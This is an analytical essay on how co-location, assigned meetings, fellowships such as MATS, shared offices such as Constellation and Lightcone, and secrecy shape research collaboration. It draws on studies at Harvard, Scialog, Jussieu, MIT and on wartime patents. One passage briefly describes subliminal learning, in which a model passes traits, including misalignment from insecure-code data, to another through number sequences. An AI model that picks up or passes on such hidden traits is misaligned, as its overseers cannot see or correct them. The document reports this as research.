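In the weeks after the event, sharing a room helped people in the same clinical area, but over the next six years it seems to have helped people whose interests overlapped only partly. Lane and colleagues attribute the change to the effort of starting a collaboration. With a deadline five weeks away, two neurologists could begin at once because they shared a vocabulary and could judge each other's ideas. A neurologist and an oncologist would first have had to find a problem that interested them both.

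Over several years that difficulty matters less, and the drawbacks of similarity have time to appear. Two people in the same field have less to teach each other. They may also compete for grants and credit, so discovering in conversation that they are working on the same thing can lead them to pursue different work. People whose interests partly overlap can understand each other and still have something to teach each other.

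Limited funding may also explain the contrast. The school planned to fund at most 15 of the larger projects and received about 175 proposals for them, so most of the extra joint applications presumably failed and led to no papers. Same-field pairs who did apply together later wrote about 3.7 more joint papers than other same-field pairs, so the quick matches had some value. Because both results rest on few pairs, some of the contrast may be noise.

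Partial overlap also makes sense for chance discovery, but for a different reason. Someone with the same training as the discoverer is likely to dismiss an oddity for the same reasons the discoverer would, while someone from a remote field may not see that it is odd. The Harvard data fit this idea but do not establish it, because nobody recorded which collaborations began with something unexpected.

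### Discussion groups at the Scialog conferences

The Scialog conferences are more intense. An American foundation, the Research Corporation for Science Advancement, brings together about 50 early-career scientists for three days, assigns them to discussion groups, and invites them to form teams and apply for money before they leave. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied four of these conferences, on subjects from astrophysics to energy storage.

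They assumed that everyone in a session speaks for equally long. If a session of *N* people lasts *T* minutes, the effective time two of them spend together is

time = 2*T*/*N*.

A 75-minute session of twelve people gives each pair 12.5 minutes of effective time together, while 30 minutes in a group of four gives each pair 15. Pairs who later formed a team had spent 63% more effective time together than pairs who did not.

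An algorithm, rather than a lottery, chose the groups to mix disciplines and separate people who knew each other. For one conference, Zajdela and colleagues reconstructed 2,500 other schedules that the algorithm had rated almost as highly as the real one. The real schedule gave the eventual team-mates more time together than over 99% of these alternatives, and the only exceptions had exactly the same small groups. If shared sessions had no influence, the alternatives would have given them about as much time together as the real schedule did. The difference is good evidence that the small groups helped create the teams, although the organisers made the final choice of schedule using their own criteria.

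Among Scialog participants who had not known each other, about 15% of pairs who shared a small group formed a team, compared with 1.7% of those who could have shared one but didn't. The ratio is 8.7, compared with 1.75 at Harvard. One reason must be that Scialog participants had to find partners at the conference itself. Another is that people in a group of four can't avoid each other. Dividing the Harvard effect by the extra share of pairs who talked, as Lane and colleagues did for papers, implies that a conversation there raised the chance of a joint application about sevenfold. This assumes that sharing a room works only through conversation, but it suggests that the two events differed mainly in how many people talked to each other.

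Zajdela and colleagues also modelled how a pair's chance *P* of teaming up changes over time. In the simplest version,

d*P*/d*t* = *S* *i* (1 − *P*) − *W* *P* (1 − *i*),

where *i* is the intensity of interaction, from 0 to 1, and *S* and *W* are the speeds at which a connection strengthens and weakens. When interaction stops, *P* drifts back to zero, as though the two people had forgotten each other. A version with a threshold fitted better. In that version, a pair who interact intensely enough settle at a higher *P* and stay there after the session ends. The improvement was slight at the astrophysics conference, where many participants already knew each other. If the threshold is real, half an hour in a group of four could achieve something that several crowded sessions could not.

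Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, extended the analysis to teams of three. Three participants might all have met in one session, each pair might have met separately, or only one or two of the pairs might have met. Half an hour together in a group of three multiplied the odds of becoming a team by 22, from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 900. The same amount of effective time multiplied the odds by about 13 if all three pairs had met separately, and by 2.4 if only one pair had.

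Only 52 trios formed teams, and the gap between meeting together and meeting in separate pairs is within the margin of error. But separate meetings would require three sessions instead of one, so organisers who want to form trios have a practical reason to seat all three people together. Zajdela and Landry state that their evidence is not causal and suggest repeating the test with alternative schedules.

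All these events offered money for joint proposals, and participants came prepared to look for partners. Interaction had no significant effect on whether a Scialog proposal won funding. None of these studies shows that assigned conversations lead to discoveries.

### Fellowships as arranged meetings

Alignment fellowships bring newcomers together with mentors, and usually with each other, for ten weeks to about five months, much longer than the Harvard meetings. The largest, MATS, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026 and has since moved to three cohorts a year. PIBBSS, now part of Principles of Intelligence, brings in researchers who study complex or intelligent behaviour in other fields. OpenAI's pilot programme (OpenAI, 2026) runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and welcomes social scientists as well as computer scientists. Its fellows have mentors at the company but no access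 to its internal systems.

| Programme | Fellows | Backgrounds | How fellows and mentors find each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 120 in summer 2026 | Open to all; experience in AI safety not required | Research groups rank applicants; some then match fellows to projects |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Over 200 since early 2025 | Computer science, physics, mathematics, cybersecurity | Mentors pitch projects and fellows choose |
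| PIBBSS | About 20 in winter 2026–27 | Neuroscience, ecology, philosophy, linguistics and others | Interviews, in which applicants also develop a project |

In the largest group of mentors at MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start. Fellows try some out for about a week and submit their preferences, and in the second week they receive a project and the mentor who pitched it. They therefore meet many possible partners before they start their assigned project. In one cybersecurity group, the mentors assign the direction. In other groups, fellows may choose among proposed projects, pitch their own or agree on a topic with their mentor.

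It is hard to say how many fellows come from other disciplines. Nearly all PIBBSS fellows should, because the program is designed that way. MATS and Anthropic encourage applications from outside machine learning, but their announcements don't give the proportion who get in.

The MATS selection process for summer 2026 favoured people whose experience was close to the research they wanted to join. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's data, describes how applicants to the empirical track were scored. Research skill made up half the score, but the programme multiplied it by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. Three applicants with 80 points for research and 70 for everything else would therefore total 75, 69 and 59 respectively. The roughly 600 highest scorers reached the final stage.

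This is reasonable if the aim is a paper after 12 weeks. A fellowship has a deadline, as the Harvard grant call did, and similar people get started faster. But if partial overlap brings benefits over years, the programme may be turning away some of the people most likely to notice what its mentors miss. PIBBSS takes the opposite approach. Comparing the two programmes' publications wouldn't settle which is right, because the programmes admit different people and have different goals for them.

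### What the programmes report

MATS counts over 215 publications in four years, with more than 17,000 citations, and reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35% have joined the company. An earlier Anthropic posting gave higher figures, with over 80% producing papers and over 40% receiving job offers. That posting counted papers produced and offers received rather than papers published and jobs accepted, and recent fellows have had less time to publish, so the lower figures do not necessarily mean the programme has become worse.

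Sources disagree about what alumni gained. MATS tells applicants that connections with peers have had the largest effect on alumni years later. In the alumni survey behind *Where do MATS alumni go?*, however, 32 people credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional connections. The analysis concludes that connections and credentials dominate, which overlooks skills, the most common answer. It also warns that the 123 respondents were probably the more engaged and successful alumni.

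The best-known finding to come out of a fellowship is probably subliminal learning, in which one model passes traits to another through number sequences. Researchers also tested the effect with the insecure-code dataset. A model that "loves owls" can pass on that preference even after rigorous filtering of the sequences, but only if both models started from the same base model. Two Anthropic fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, worked on the project with mentors including Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, whose group had found emergent misalignment. The programme thus brought together newcomers, a frontier lab and an outside non-profit.

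This surprising finding would be a good example of what an unplanned pairing can produce, but nothing shows that the pairing was unplanned. Anthropic names the people but doesn't say how they came to work together. It normally matches people deliberately, so it may have done so here.

### What random matching could show

None of these figures measures the effect of the fellowships. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. People who get through such a selective process might well have published, found jobs in the field and met each other without the programme.

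However, those numbers make selection look more precise than it is. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) compares application data with mentors' later ratings of the fellows, and concludes that the data explain at most about 25% of the variation. Its figures for three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%, so "about a quarter, and sometimes much less" would be more accurate. One coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. The analysis covers only admitted fellows, and application data might separate strong from weak candidates better across the whole pool. Near the cut-off, though, reviewers are probably close to guessing, so a lottery there would have little downside. If MATS filled some of its last places at random from its waiting list, which had about 63 people in 2026, it could compare those who got places with those who didn't a few years later.

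Such a lottery would measure the effect of the whole programme, including its money and prestige. To isolate the effect of who meets whom, a programme would have to randomise within a cohort. It could let fellows list several acceptable mentors, then assign one of them at random, so that some fellows get a mentor close to their own background and others get one further from it. If half the fellows with close mentors published within two years, and 65% of the others did, the programme would need about 170 fellows in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Together, the two groups would be roughly a year's intake if all three MATS cohorts were as large as the summer one.

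Randomly assigning discussion groups would be easier, because nobody would have to give up a preferred mentor. A cohort of 120 contains 7,140 pairs, and ten groups of twelve would put 660 of those pairs in the same group. If 1% of pairs in different groups eventually wrote a paper together, and sharing a group doubled that rate, two cohorts would probably be enough to detect the effect. The 1% is invented, and the calculation treats pairs as independent, which is not quite true. Still, the Harvard design suits a small field because each new participant adds many pairs.

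These experiments would still count papers. Fellowships are unusually well placed to track unexpected findings directly, since research managers at MATS already meet most fellows every week. The managers could ask whether anything unexpected had happened, who had first thought it mattered, and what became of it. Their notes would include findings that fellows dropped, which published papers almost never mention.

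## Forced laboratory moves in Paris and the shared alignment offices

The Harvard meetings lasted ninety minutes and alignment fellowships last a few months, but people who work in the same building can run into each other for years. The effect of these encounters is hard to measure, because researchers who want to work together often arrange to sit together. On the Jussieu campus in Paris, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to write papers together as other laboratories, but many of them may have been neighbours because they had a lot in common. The laboratories later had to move so that asbestos could be removed.

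### Seventeen years of moves

Jussieu was the science campus of the Université Pierre et Marie Curie, and its builders had used asbestos almost everywhere. In 1996 a report on asbestos and cancer by INSERM, the French medical research institute, led the government to ban the material from public buildings. A separate public body managed the clearing of the campus and moved the laboratories in five waves between 1997 and 2014, often at short notice, giving them little say over where they went. Mathematicians and computer scientists went first because they had little equipment to move. One scientist estimated that the moves took up a year of work over a decade, while a theorist lost about a week.

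In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) used the moves as a natural experiment. The campus is a grid of towers joined by corridor buildings, and he counted two laboratories as co-located if they were in the same tower or corridor building. By 2010, the moves had brought 383 pairs of laboratories together and separated 248. Catalini used 39,527 publications to identify which pairs wrote together, then applied difference-in-differences, with pairs whose co-location had not changed as the control group.

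The moves were not random, and an influential laboratory could have lobbied for a place beside a partner it already had in mind. But joint work did not start to rise before the moves, as it probably would have if many laboratories had done this.

### Two costs of working together

Catalini distinguishes two ways distance can prevent joint work. It raises search costs, the effort of finding a partner, which the Harvard meetings lowered. It also raises execution costs, the effort of meeting, coordinating, checking each other's work and explaining complicated things once a project exists.

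The economist Robert Solow, whom Catalini quotes, had expected a career in statistics and econometrics. His office happened to be near Paul Samuelson's, and their regular conversations drew him into mainstream economics. Being nearby made it easier both to learn what Samuelson was thinking about and to keep talking to him. Because proximity does both, an increase in joint work between new neighbours can't show which effect mattered more.

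Separation is more informative because two groups that know each other's work will still know it after one of them moves. Finding collaborators in the other group stays easy, but working together immediately becomes harder.

How easily researchers can work together should also affect the quality of their joint papers. When it is easy, they may produce more weak papers by pursuing marginal ideas that they would have dropped at a distance, but they can also put more effort into their best ideas, which adds strong papers.

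| Change | If search costs matter most | If execution costs matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories move together | More joint work, mainly between groups that would not otherwise meet | More joint work, with more weak papers and more strong ones |
| Laboratories move apart | Little change | Less joint work, with fewer papers at both extremes |

### New neighbours and separated partners

Catalini estimates that co-location made joint research 3.5 times more likely. That figure appears to be the rise in a pair's chance of writing together in a given year, 1.46 percentage points, divided by the average chance for all pairs, about 0.4%. A different model, which counts joint papers, gives a ratio of about 2.5. If all 383 pairs had been co-located at once, five or six more would have written together each year, with a margin of error from one or two to about ten.

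The increase took at least two years to appear. It seems to have come mainly from pairs of laboratories that worked on different topics and cited different papers. The yearly chance of joint work rose by 1.8 points among these pairs. It rose by 0.6 points among pairs with similar topics, but that rise could be noise. Catalini takes this as support for an explanation based on search costs, because laboratories with similar interests would meet at conferences anyway. That is plausible, but the estimate for similar laboratories is so imprecise that the effect on them could have been as large as the effect on dissimilar ones.

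At Harvard, by contrast, sharing a room led to more joint applications only for people in the same clinical area, perhaps because participants had just five weeks, while a chemist and a physicist at Jussieu had years to find a problem that interested them both.

The finding people usually take from the study is that laboratories that moved apart did not write together significantly less often, but this is weak evidence that separation had no effect. The model that counts joint papers estimates a fall of 36%, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of two thirds to a rise of nearly a fifth. Laboratories with similar topics did seem to work together less after separation, though that result is only marginally significant. The study also covers only short distances, since the two laboratories farthest apart were about 450 metres from each other, an easy walk to a meeting.

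Studies of longer moves have found similar results. What's New Under the Sun's *Proximity*, a review, describes a study of inventors who moved to another city. Inventors in the old city cited the movers' new patents more than inventors in equally distant cities did, and the gap was larger when the citing inventor and the mover worked on different technologies. In a study of mathematicians, distance had no effect on who cited whom after the early 2000s, once the researchers accounted for ties such as having worked in the same place. Citations show that people still know of each other's work, which is enough for news of an odd result to spread, but they don't show that people still work together.

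### Better papers, and more weak ones?

When co-located laboratories wrote together, they were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter for its year. Papers in the least-cited quarter also seemed to become more common, as the theory predicts, but that estimate is about as large as its margin of uncertainty. Catalini points out that the weakest projects are never published, so publications are a poor way to look for them. Separated pairs produced fewer top-quarter papers than before, and the fall was statistically significant.

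These results concern established partners more than new ones. Catalini's method compares each pair with itself, so only pairs that wrote together both while they were neighbours and while they weren't provide evidence about quality. There can't have been many of these, because only 627 of the 35,805 pairs ever wrote together. The results are still useful for thinking about follow-up, because two groups may stay in touch after one leaves but do their best joint work when they are close.

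Although the moves gave laboratories new neighbours, on a typical laboratory's papers the share of campus affiliations belonging to other laboratories fell by about two percentage points. The share from laboratories in the same building rose by 1.6 points, but the share from the rest of the campus fell by 3.7. Laboratories were also less likely to try working with a group for the first time. Catalini suspects that their assigned neighbours suited them less well than the ones they would have chosen.

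This comparison is less reliable than the one between pairs, because other things about a laboratory change when it moves. Laboratories also published more during these years, so a smaller share may not mean fewer joint papers. But anyone who wants to create contact by rearranging people should count the ties lost as well as those formed.

### Twenty metres and a kitchen

Distance may matter even within a building. In the part of the Jussieu data that records floors, the effect on joint work was about twice as large for laboratories on the same floor. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied even shorter distances in one of the largest technology co-working hubs in the United States. When one of its 251 start-ups left, the managers gave the vacant office to a firm on the waiting list, so firms had little choice of neighbours.

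Roche and colleagues recorded the software each firm used to build its website and checked whether it adopted tools that another firm already had. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, being within 20 metres of the other firm raised the chance of adoption by about 3 to 3.5 percentage points. Beyond 20 metres, firms on the same floor were no more likely to adopt each other's tools than firms on different floors, except that the effect reached further when the route between two offices passed a kitchen or another common area.

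Close neighbours were also the most likely to attend the same social events, and the effect was largest between firms that attended together but were otherwise dissimilar. Choosing a web tool matters much less than recognising a discovery, but the measure records one group learning from another more directly than joint papers do. An alignment office could run a similar study with little extra effort, since it has to assign desks anyway.

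### When a whole campus went home

The pandemic left researchers with no neighbours at work. Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, analysed the email of 2,834 professors and postdoctoral researchers at MIT, which stopped in-person research on 23 March 2020. They counted a tie between two people as weak if it was a local bridge, meaning that the two had no email contacts in common.

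When the campus closed, the number of new weak ties formed each weekday fell by 38.7%, from roughly 98 to 60. The number of weak ties in use on a given day fell by only 6.2%, and the number of connections between research units did not change detectably. Existing ties mostly lasted while new ones became rarer, which fits the idea that proximity matters more for meeting people than for staying in touch.

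Carmody and colleagues also report a cumulative loss of about 5,100 weak ties by July 2021, or 1.8 per person. This total seems to be a sum of weekly shortfalls, so a tie missing for ten weeks would count ten times. Averaged over the 72 weeks, it is about 71 missing ties on a typical day, out of some 900. The cumulative loss of *new* weak ties, the figure that matters most for chance encounters, was not statistically significant.

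If a lack of chance encounters caused the loss of new weak ties, the loss should be greatest among people with nearby offices. New weak ties fell between researchers in different laboratories within 150 metres of each other. The estimated loss at 150 to 650 metres was larger, but too uncertain to rule out a gain. New weak ties within the same laboratory rose, probably because people now emailed colleagues they would otherwise have asked in person. The switch to email could also have hidden some of the loss between laboratories.

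MIT reopened in September 2021, and many laboratories let people come in for up to three days a week. The proportion of new weak ties that formed between nearby researchers then rose more than expected, but the overall number of new ties did not clearly recover. Given the timing, the closure probably reduced new ties, but the pandemic also cancelled travel and large events, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the closure.

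### Distant teams and breakthrough ideas

Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, studied whether distance affects the kind of work a team produces. They used 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications, and counted a team as remote if its members were in more than one city. They identified breakthroughs with a disruption score between −1 and 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, and low if they tend to cite both. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores just below zero.

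The proportion of papers with a score above zero fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams spread over more than 600 kilometres. Most of this gap reflects other differences between the teams. When Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size and other factors, including who the authors were, the proportions were 20.4% and 19.5%, a gap of less than one percentage point.

Their more striking evidence comes from 89,575 papers that state what each author contributed. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time in local teams but 51% of the time in remote ones, while their share of the experimental work barely changed. In remote teams, two authors were also less likely to conceive research together if their citation counts were very different, but in local teams the difference did not matter. If distance is the cause, newcomers have the most to gain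 from being in the room when senior people choose a problem. But teams may also seek out a distant partner because they already have an idea and need someone to run a particular experiment.

Other studies disagree about whether distributed teams are still at a disadvantage. In VoxEU's *Disrupting science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente report that, over the whole period since the 1960s, splitting up a team that started in one place lowered its chance of producing disruptive work by about two percentage points, from an average of 10%. After 2010, however, distributed teams did better than local ones. The researchers attribute this to better tools for remote work and to members drawing on colleagues in several places. Lin and colleagues still found a disadvantage in the period after 2000. Both results can be right, because a reversal after 2010 could disappear in an average that starts in 2000.

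Later work has not settled the matter. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) found in 1.6 million preprints that co-authors have been markedly further apart since 2021. They also found that since 2020, preprints unrelated to COVID-19 have received fewer citations in their first year. They blame the loss of spontaneous meetings, but they have no comparison group of researchers who stayed in their offices, so anything else that changed after 2020 could be responsible. Wu told Physics World that the result surprised him because remote teams had historically produced more cited but less innovative work. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that growth in the number of citations distorts the disruption score.

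The small gap in disruption is a weak argument against remote teams in alignment research. People at eight institutions in four countries produced the emergent misalignment finding, although the conversation that saved it took place at home.

### The Lightcone Offices

Several organisations have tried to give alignment researchers the kind of neighbours that Jussieu's laboratories got by accident. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 and closed it in March 2023. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* contains Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace's internal messages about the decision.

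The offices cost $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 a month in food and drink and $5,000 a month in contractors, plus about $75,000 a year in staff time. That came to around $1,100 a month for each of the just over 100 people with more or less permanent access. Habryka thought the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had started in a flexible rented space and kept putting off a long lease. Between 500 and 600 people used the offices at some point. FAR (now FAR.AI, which runs the Alignment Workshops), AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. Fellows from MATS, then called SERI MATS, came for two and a half months at a time.

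The offices closed mainly because Habryka had lost confidence in the community they served, rather than because they failed to bring people together. His doubts grew especially after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had supported much of that community. He also feared that the growth of the alignment field was speeding up the development of dangerous AI, in which case an office that made the field more productive could do harm. Pace added that running a second site took too much of the team's attention, and that it is hard to experiment with an office once people depend on it.

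But Pace also thought that few new projects had come from collaborations in the space, except between people who already had a long history together. This is one organiser's impression, and he noted exceptions, such as a series of mathematics talks. He also said he had learned of further benefits from interviews with 16 users.

Even if Pace was right, the offices had been open for only 17 months when he wrote, and joint papers at Jussieu took at least two years to appear. The offices' users were also mostly people in one small field who could read each other's work online, and Catalini found no clear benefit for similar laboratories.

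Lightcone's choice of members probably made this worse. The team favoured people whose work it respected and people in good standing with the field's main funders and organisations. Habryka regretted giving in to pressure to keep out "interesting but socially slightly awkward people". A newcomer with odd views might have annoyed other members, but might also have recognised something that everyone else had dismissed.

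Lightcone has since renovated a seven-building campus in Berkeley, Lighthaven, which mainly hosts events. *The Lighthaven Campus is Open for Bookings* gave a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day. In a later comment on the closure, a member of the Lightcone team said the campus had 10 to 20 permanent residents and was less insular because it attracts people from neighbouring communities. Charging for space also made relations with users less awkward.

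### Constellation and the other shared offices

The best-documented shared office in 2026 is Constellation, a non-profit research centre also in Berkeley. More than 100 researchers work there, about a tenth of the estimated 1,100 people in technical AI safety, policy and advocacy in 2025. They include staff of Redwood Research. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, a new group of visitors arrives each quarter from universities, non-profits, AI companies, think tanks and governments, and stays for three to six months.

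Company staff and academics mix there, at least to some extent. The people who praise the centre on Constellation's website include a mathematics professor at Cornell, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic writes that conversations there were essential to forming his views on AI threats. Constellation also helps to run the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships. This evidence doesn't show how often the two groups meet, and company staff may not be free to discuss the results most useful to outsiders.

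*Astra Fellowship*, which describes Constellation's research fellowship, lists a stipend of $8,400 a month and a research budget of about $15,000 a month for five months, or $117,000 per fellow. A desk with meals at the Lightcone Offices' prices would add only about 5% to that, so choosing a researcher's neighbours costs little compared with supporting the researcher.

The strongest claim about results is in Constellation's *Network & Research*, which states that some papers exist only because their authors met at the centre. It features four papers but doesn't specify which of them this applies to. One, on subliminal learning, came out of the Anthropic fellowship, with Marks among the mentors, so its authors could have met through the fellowship's matching, over lunch at Constellation, or both. The claim would be much easier to assess if Constellation published who first spoke to whom, and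 about what.

FAR.AI also opened a co-working space in Berkeley, FAR.Labs, and the London Initiative for Safe AI opened one in London. With Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR.Labs all in Berkeley, the city is the field's clearest hub. Being in the same city makes it easier for two people who already have a project to work together, because they can meet the same afternoon. It helps less with finding people to work with. Start-ups 30 metres apart on one floor can fail to learn from each other, so researchers in separate offices across Berkeley can't count on running into anyone, although parties and talks must help.

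### Permanent desks or rotating visits

If ties last after people move apart, a desk is most valuable while its occupant is still meeting people, and the office should give it to someone new after that. An office with 100 desks, for example, could give all of them to permanent members, or give 50 to permanent members and 50 to visitors who change every six months.

| Over two years | 100 permanent members | 50 permanent members, 50 rotating desks |
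|---|---|---|
| People who work there | 100 | 250 |
| Pairs who overlap | 4,950 | 16,125 |
| Time each pair has | Two years | Two years for 1,225 pairs, six months for the rest |

Each office contains 4,950 pairs at any moment, so rotation leaves total contact unchanged but spreads it over more than three times as many pairs. This is an improvement if a pair's first six months together are worth more than the following eighteen.

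The Jussieu data don't show whether six months is long enough. Joint papers appeared there only after two years, but a paper is published long after the conversation that led to it, and alignment researchers work faster than most. Fellows often produce a paper in a few months. The Harvard experiment also suggests that even a brief meeting can have effects years later. Six months is probably long enough to find out what someone works on and whether they are worth asking about an odd result.

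A visit may not be long enough to do the best joint work. Laboratories that were separated at Jussieu apparently kept writing together but had fewer highly cited papers. An office that relies on visits should therefore let people come back when they find something to work on together. Constellation limits visiting fellows to six months in any two years, which is a sensible way to let more people meet but could get in the way of follow-up. It also offers short visits and continuing access to selected people, so it could make exceptions for collaborators with a promising result.

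Who visits matters at least as much as how long they stay. An earlier call, *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation due June 13*, was for people who had not spent much time in the office and was meant to make visits easier from outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Inviting such people is a good way to create ties that would not otherwise form. But applicants now have to be working full-time on AI safety or something close to it. A shared building is useful for meeting people who don't attend the field's conferences, and this requirement excludes most of them. Giving a few desks to researchers from more distant subjects would come closer to what happened at Jussieu, if they stayed long enough to find a common problem.

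There is also a case for keeping some permanent members, who can introduce visitors to people and remember that last year's visitor saw the same strange result. Permanent members who share a building for years may come to think alike, as the Jussieu laboratories' reference lists suggest. Those lists were about 20% more similar five years after the laboratories became neighbours. A mixed office with regular visitors seems more likely to produce chance discoveries, though the evidence for this comes from joint papers, emails and web tools. Seating visitors among the permanent members, close to a kitchen, would cost almost nothing.

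## Secrecy in wartime patents, mouse genetics and alignment research

Sharing a kitchen with another group is of limited use if one group isn't allowed to talk about its work. Alignment researchers often keep findings to themselves, because a result about how AI systems work may also help someone build a more powerful or dangerous one. Two economic studies give an idea of how much such secrecy hinders research. One examines inventions that the US government kept secret during the Second World War, and the other examines laboratory mice that few biologists could use freely, though any of them could read about the mice.

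### Eleven thousand secret inventions

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to forbid inventors from disclosing an invention if publication might harm public safety or defence. Examiners sent applications related to defence to a special office, where staff from four government agencies reviewed them. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy. The inventor received a standard letter and had no right of appeal. Anyone who disclosed the invention risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Patent Office also stopped processing the application, so the inventor had no patent.

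The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. In the peak years, they covered 71% of the cryptography applications that eventually led to patents, and 61% of those in radar. The office lifted nearly all of the orders at once on 30 November 1945. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) uses the sudden end of wartime patent secrecy as a natural experiment. Comparing secret patents directly with others would hide any harm from secrecy, because officials had picked out important inventions, and secret patents later received more citations than others from the same field and year. Gross instead tested whether later patents were less likely to cite an invention that had been secret for longer. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for years, while one filed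 in 1945 came out within months. Secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent on 1940 inventions and almost nothing for those of 1945.

Across all patents, the length of secrecy had no measurable effect on whether a patent was cited. It did matter for inventors and firms that had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the government's wartime research. In that group, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive at least one citation than those filed in 1940, after Gross adjusted for the usual differences between years and fields. Applications that officials had reviewed and cleared showed no such pattern, so secrecy probably caused the difference, rather than whatever had led officials to review an application.

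Patent examiners chose most of the citations, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related but not that one inventor had read about the other's work. Patents printed before 1947 also listed no citations. Gross avoided this second problem by tracing new technical words through the titles of later patents, and got similar results.

Other details fit the idea that secrecy kept people from reading about inventions. The length of secrecy affected how often other people's patents cited an invention, but not how often its owner's later patents did. The effect was clearest for the first one or two citations and undetectable at higher numbers. Apparently people built on the major inventions anyway, and secrecy hurt inventions that only one or two people would ever have built on. An odd, unexplained experimental result is probably more like these lesser inventions.

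The loss seems to have been temporary. Patents filed three or four years later were more likely to cite an invention that had been secret only briefly than one kept secret for longer, but the difference faded among patents filed after that. People still built on the hidden inventions, but later than they otherwise would have.

### Firms that changed direction

Secrecy also affected what firms worked on after the war. Gross studied firms with prewar patents and at least one secret wartime application, and examined how their later patenting varied with the share of their wartime applications that had become secret. The table gives the estimated difference in the chance of patenting in a field between a firm whose wartime applications there were all secret and a firm with hardly any secret applications there. For a firm with half its applications secret, the difference would be half as large.

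| Firms | 1946–50 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −27 points | −25 points |
| Without an OSRD contract | −40 points | −26 points |
| With an OSRD contract | No clear change | No clear change |
| With fewer than 20 patents before the war | −67 points | −40 points |

These firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks it more likely that they cut back their research, because small firms reacted most even though large firms would find it easier to switch to trade secrets. However, the estimate for small firms was already down 27 points in the late 1930s, before any secrecy orders. That figure could be noise, but part of the fall may have begun before the orders.

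A lasting shift away from a field is a different kind of loss from a delayed citation, because researchers who leave are no longer there to recognise the next oddity. Young alignment researchers have even more reason to leave a subject they can't publish on, since they need public work to show their next employer.

Gross also checked whether the secrecy had worked. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and tracked their use in the text of other patents and in millions of scanned books. Words from secret patents, such as "radar", were no more common than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. Similarly, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues of the chemical company DuPont, compared with about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents.

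So the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, though they weren't the only cause, because the government was also classifying its own work in the same fields. The test can't show what enemy governments knew, because spies had sources other than published books.

### Mice with conditions attached

The wartime secrecy orders hid the findings themselves. Mouse geneticists published their findings in journals, but a company controlled the mice that researchers needed to build on that work.

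DuPont held the rights to two methods of engineering mice. One produces "oncomice", which carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer, and the other, Cre-lox, lets researchers switch off a gene in a single tissue. Academics needed a licence to use such mice. The licence required annual reports on their experiments, limited the exchange of mice between colleagues and entitled DuPont to revenue from any commercial product that followed. Engineering a new mouse themselves took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to let academics use the mice for free under a simple licence, and the non-profit Jackson Laboratory distributed them.

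Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared papers about these mice with papers about mice whose availability had not changed. Most of the comparison group were "knock-out" mice, which make a good control because the University of Utah had patented the method but never enforced the patent. The 2009 working version covers 2,171 papers, each introducing a new mouse, and the agreements affected 130 of them. Researchers who use a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations are a reasonable measure of how much a mouse is used.

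After the agreements, annual citations of the affected papers rose 30% relative to those of the other papers. Murray and colleagues also separated citations by whether the senior author or institution had cited the paper before. Aghion's lecture slides *Économie de la science* (2016) give the corresponding figures for subject keywords and journals.

| Change in annual citations | Had appeared before | New to this mouse |
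|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +13%, could be chance | +38% |
| Institutions | +13% | +27% |
| Subject keywords | −7.5%, could be chance | +26% |
| Journals | +20% | +38% |

Most of the increase came from people who had not worked with the mouse before, and they used it to study new subjects. Papers normally attract fewer new keywords as they age, because later work covers similar ground. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows this decline reversing for the affected papers once the mice became easier to get.

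The evidence for a contrast between new and established users is weaker than it looks in the table. When the team allowed the affected papers to follow their own trend, the immediate rise in total citations shrank to about 15%, with roughly 5% more growth in each following year. In that version, citations by new and established authors increased at almost the same rate. The estimate for Cre-lox, where the agreements changed most, is also based on only 28 papers.

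The 2016 article reports that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, although free access could remove the incentive to create new research tools. This finding may not carry over to companies that spend billions on training models, because most academic mouse-makers weren't hoping to profit from licences.

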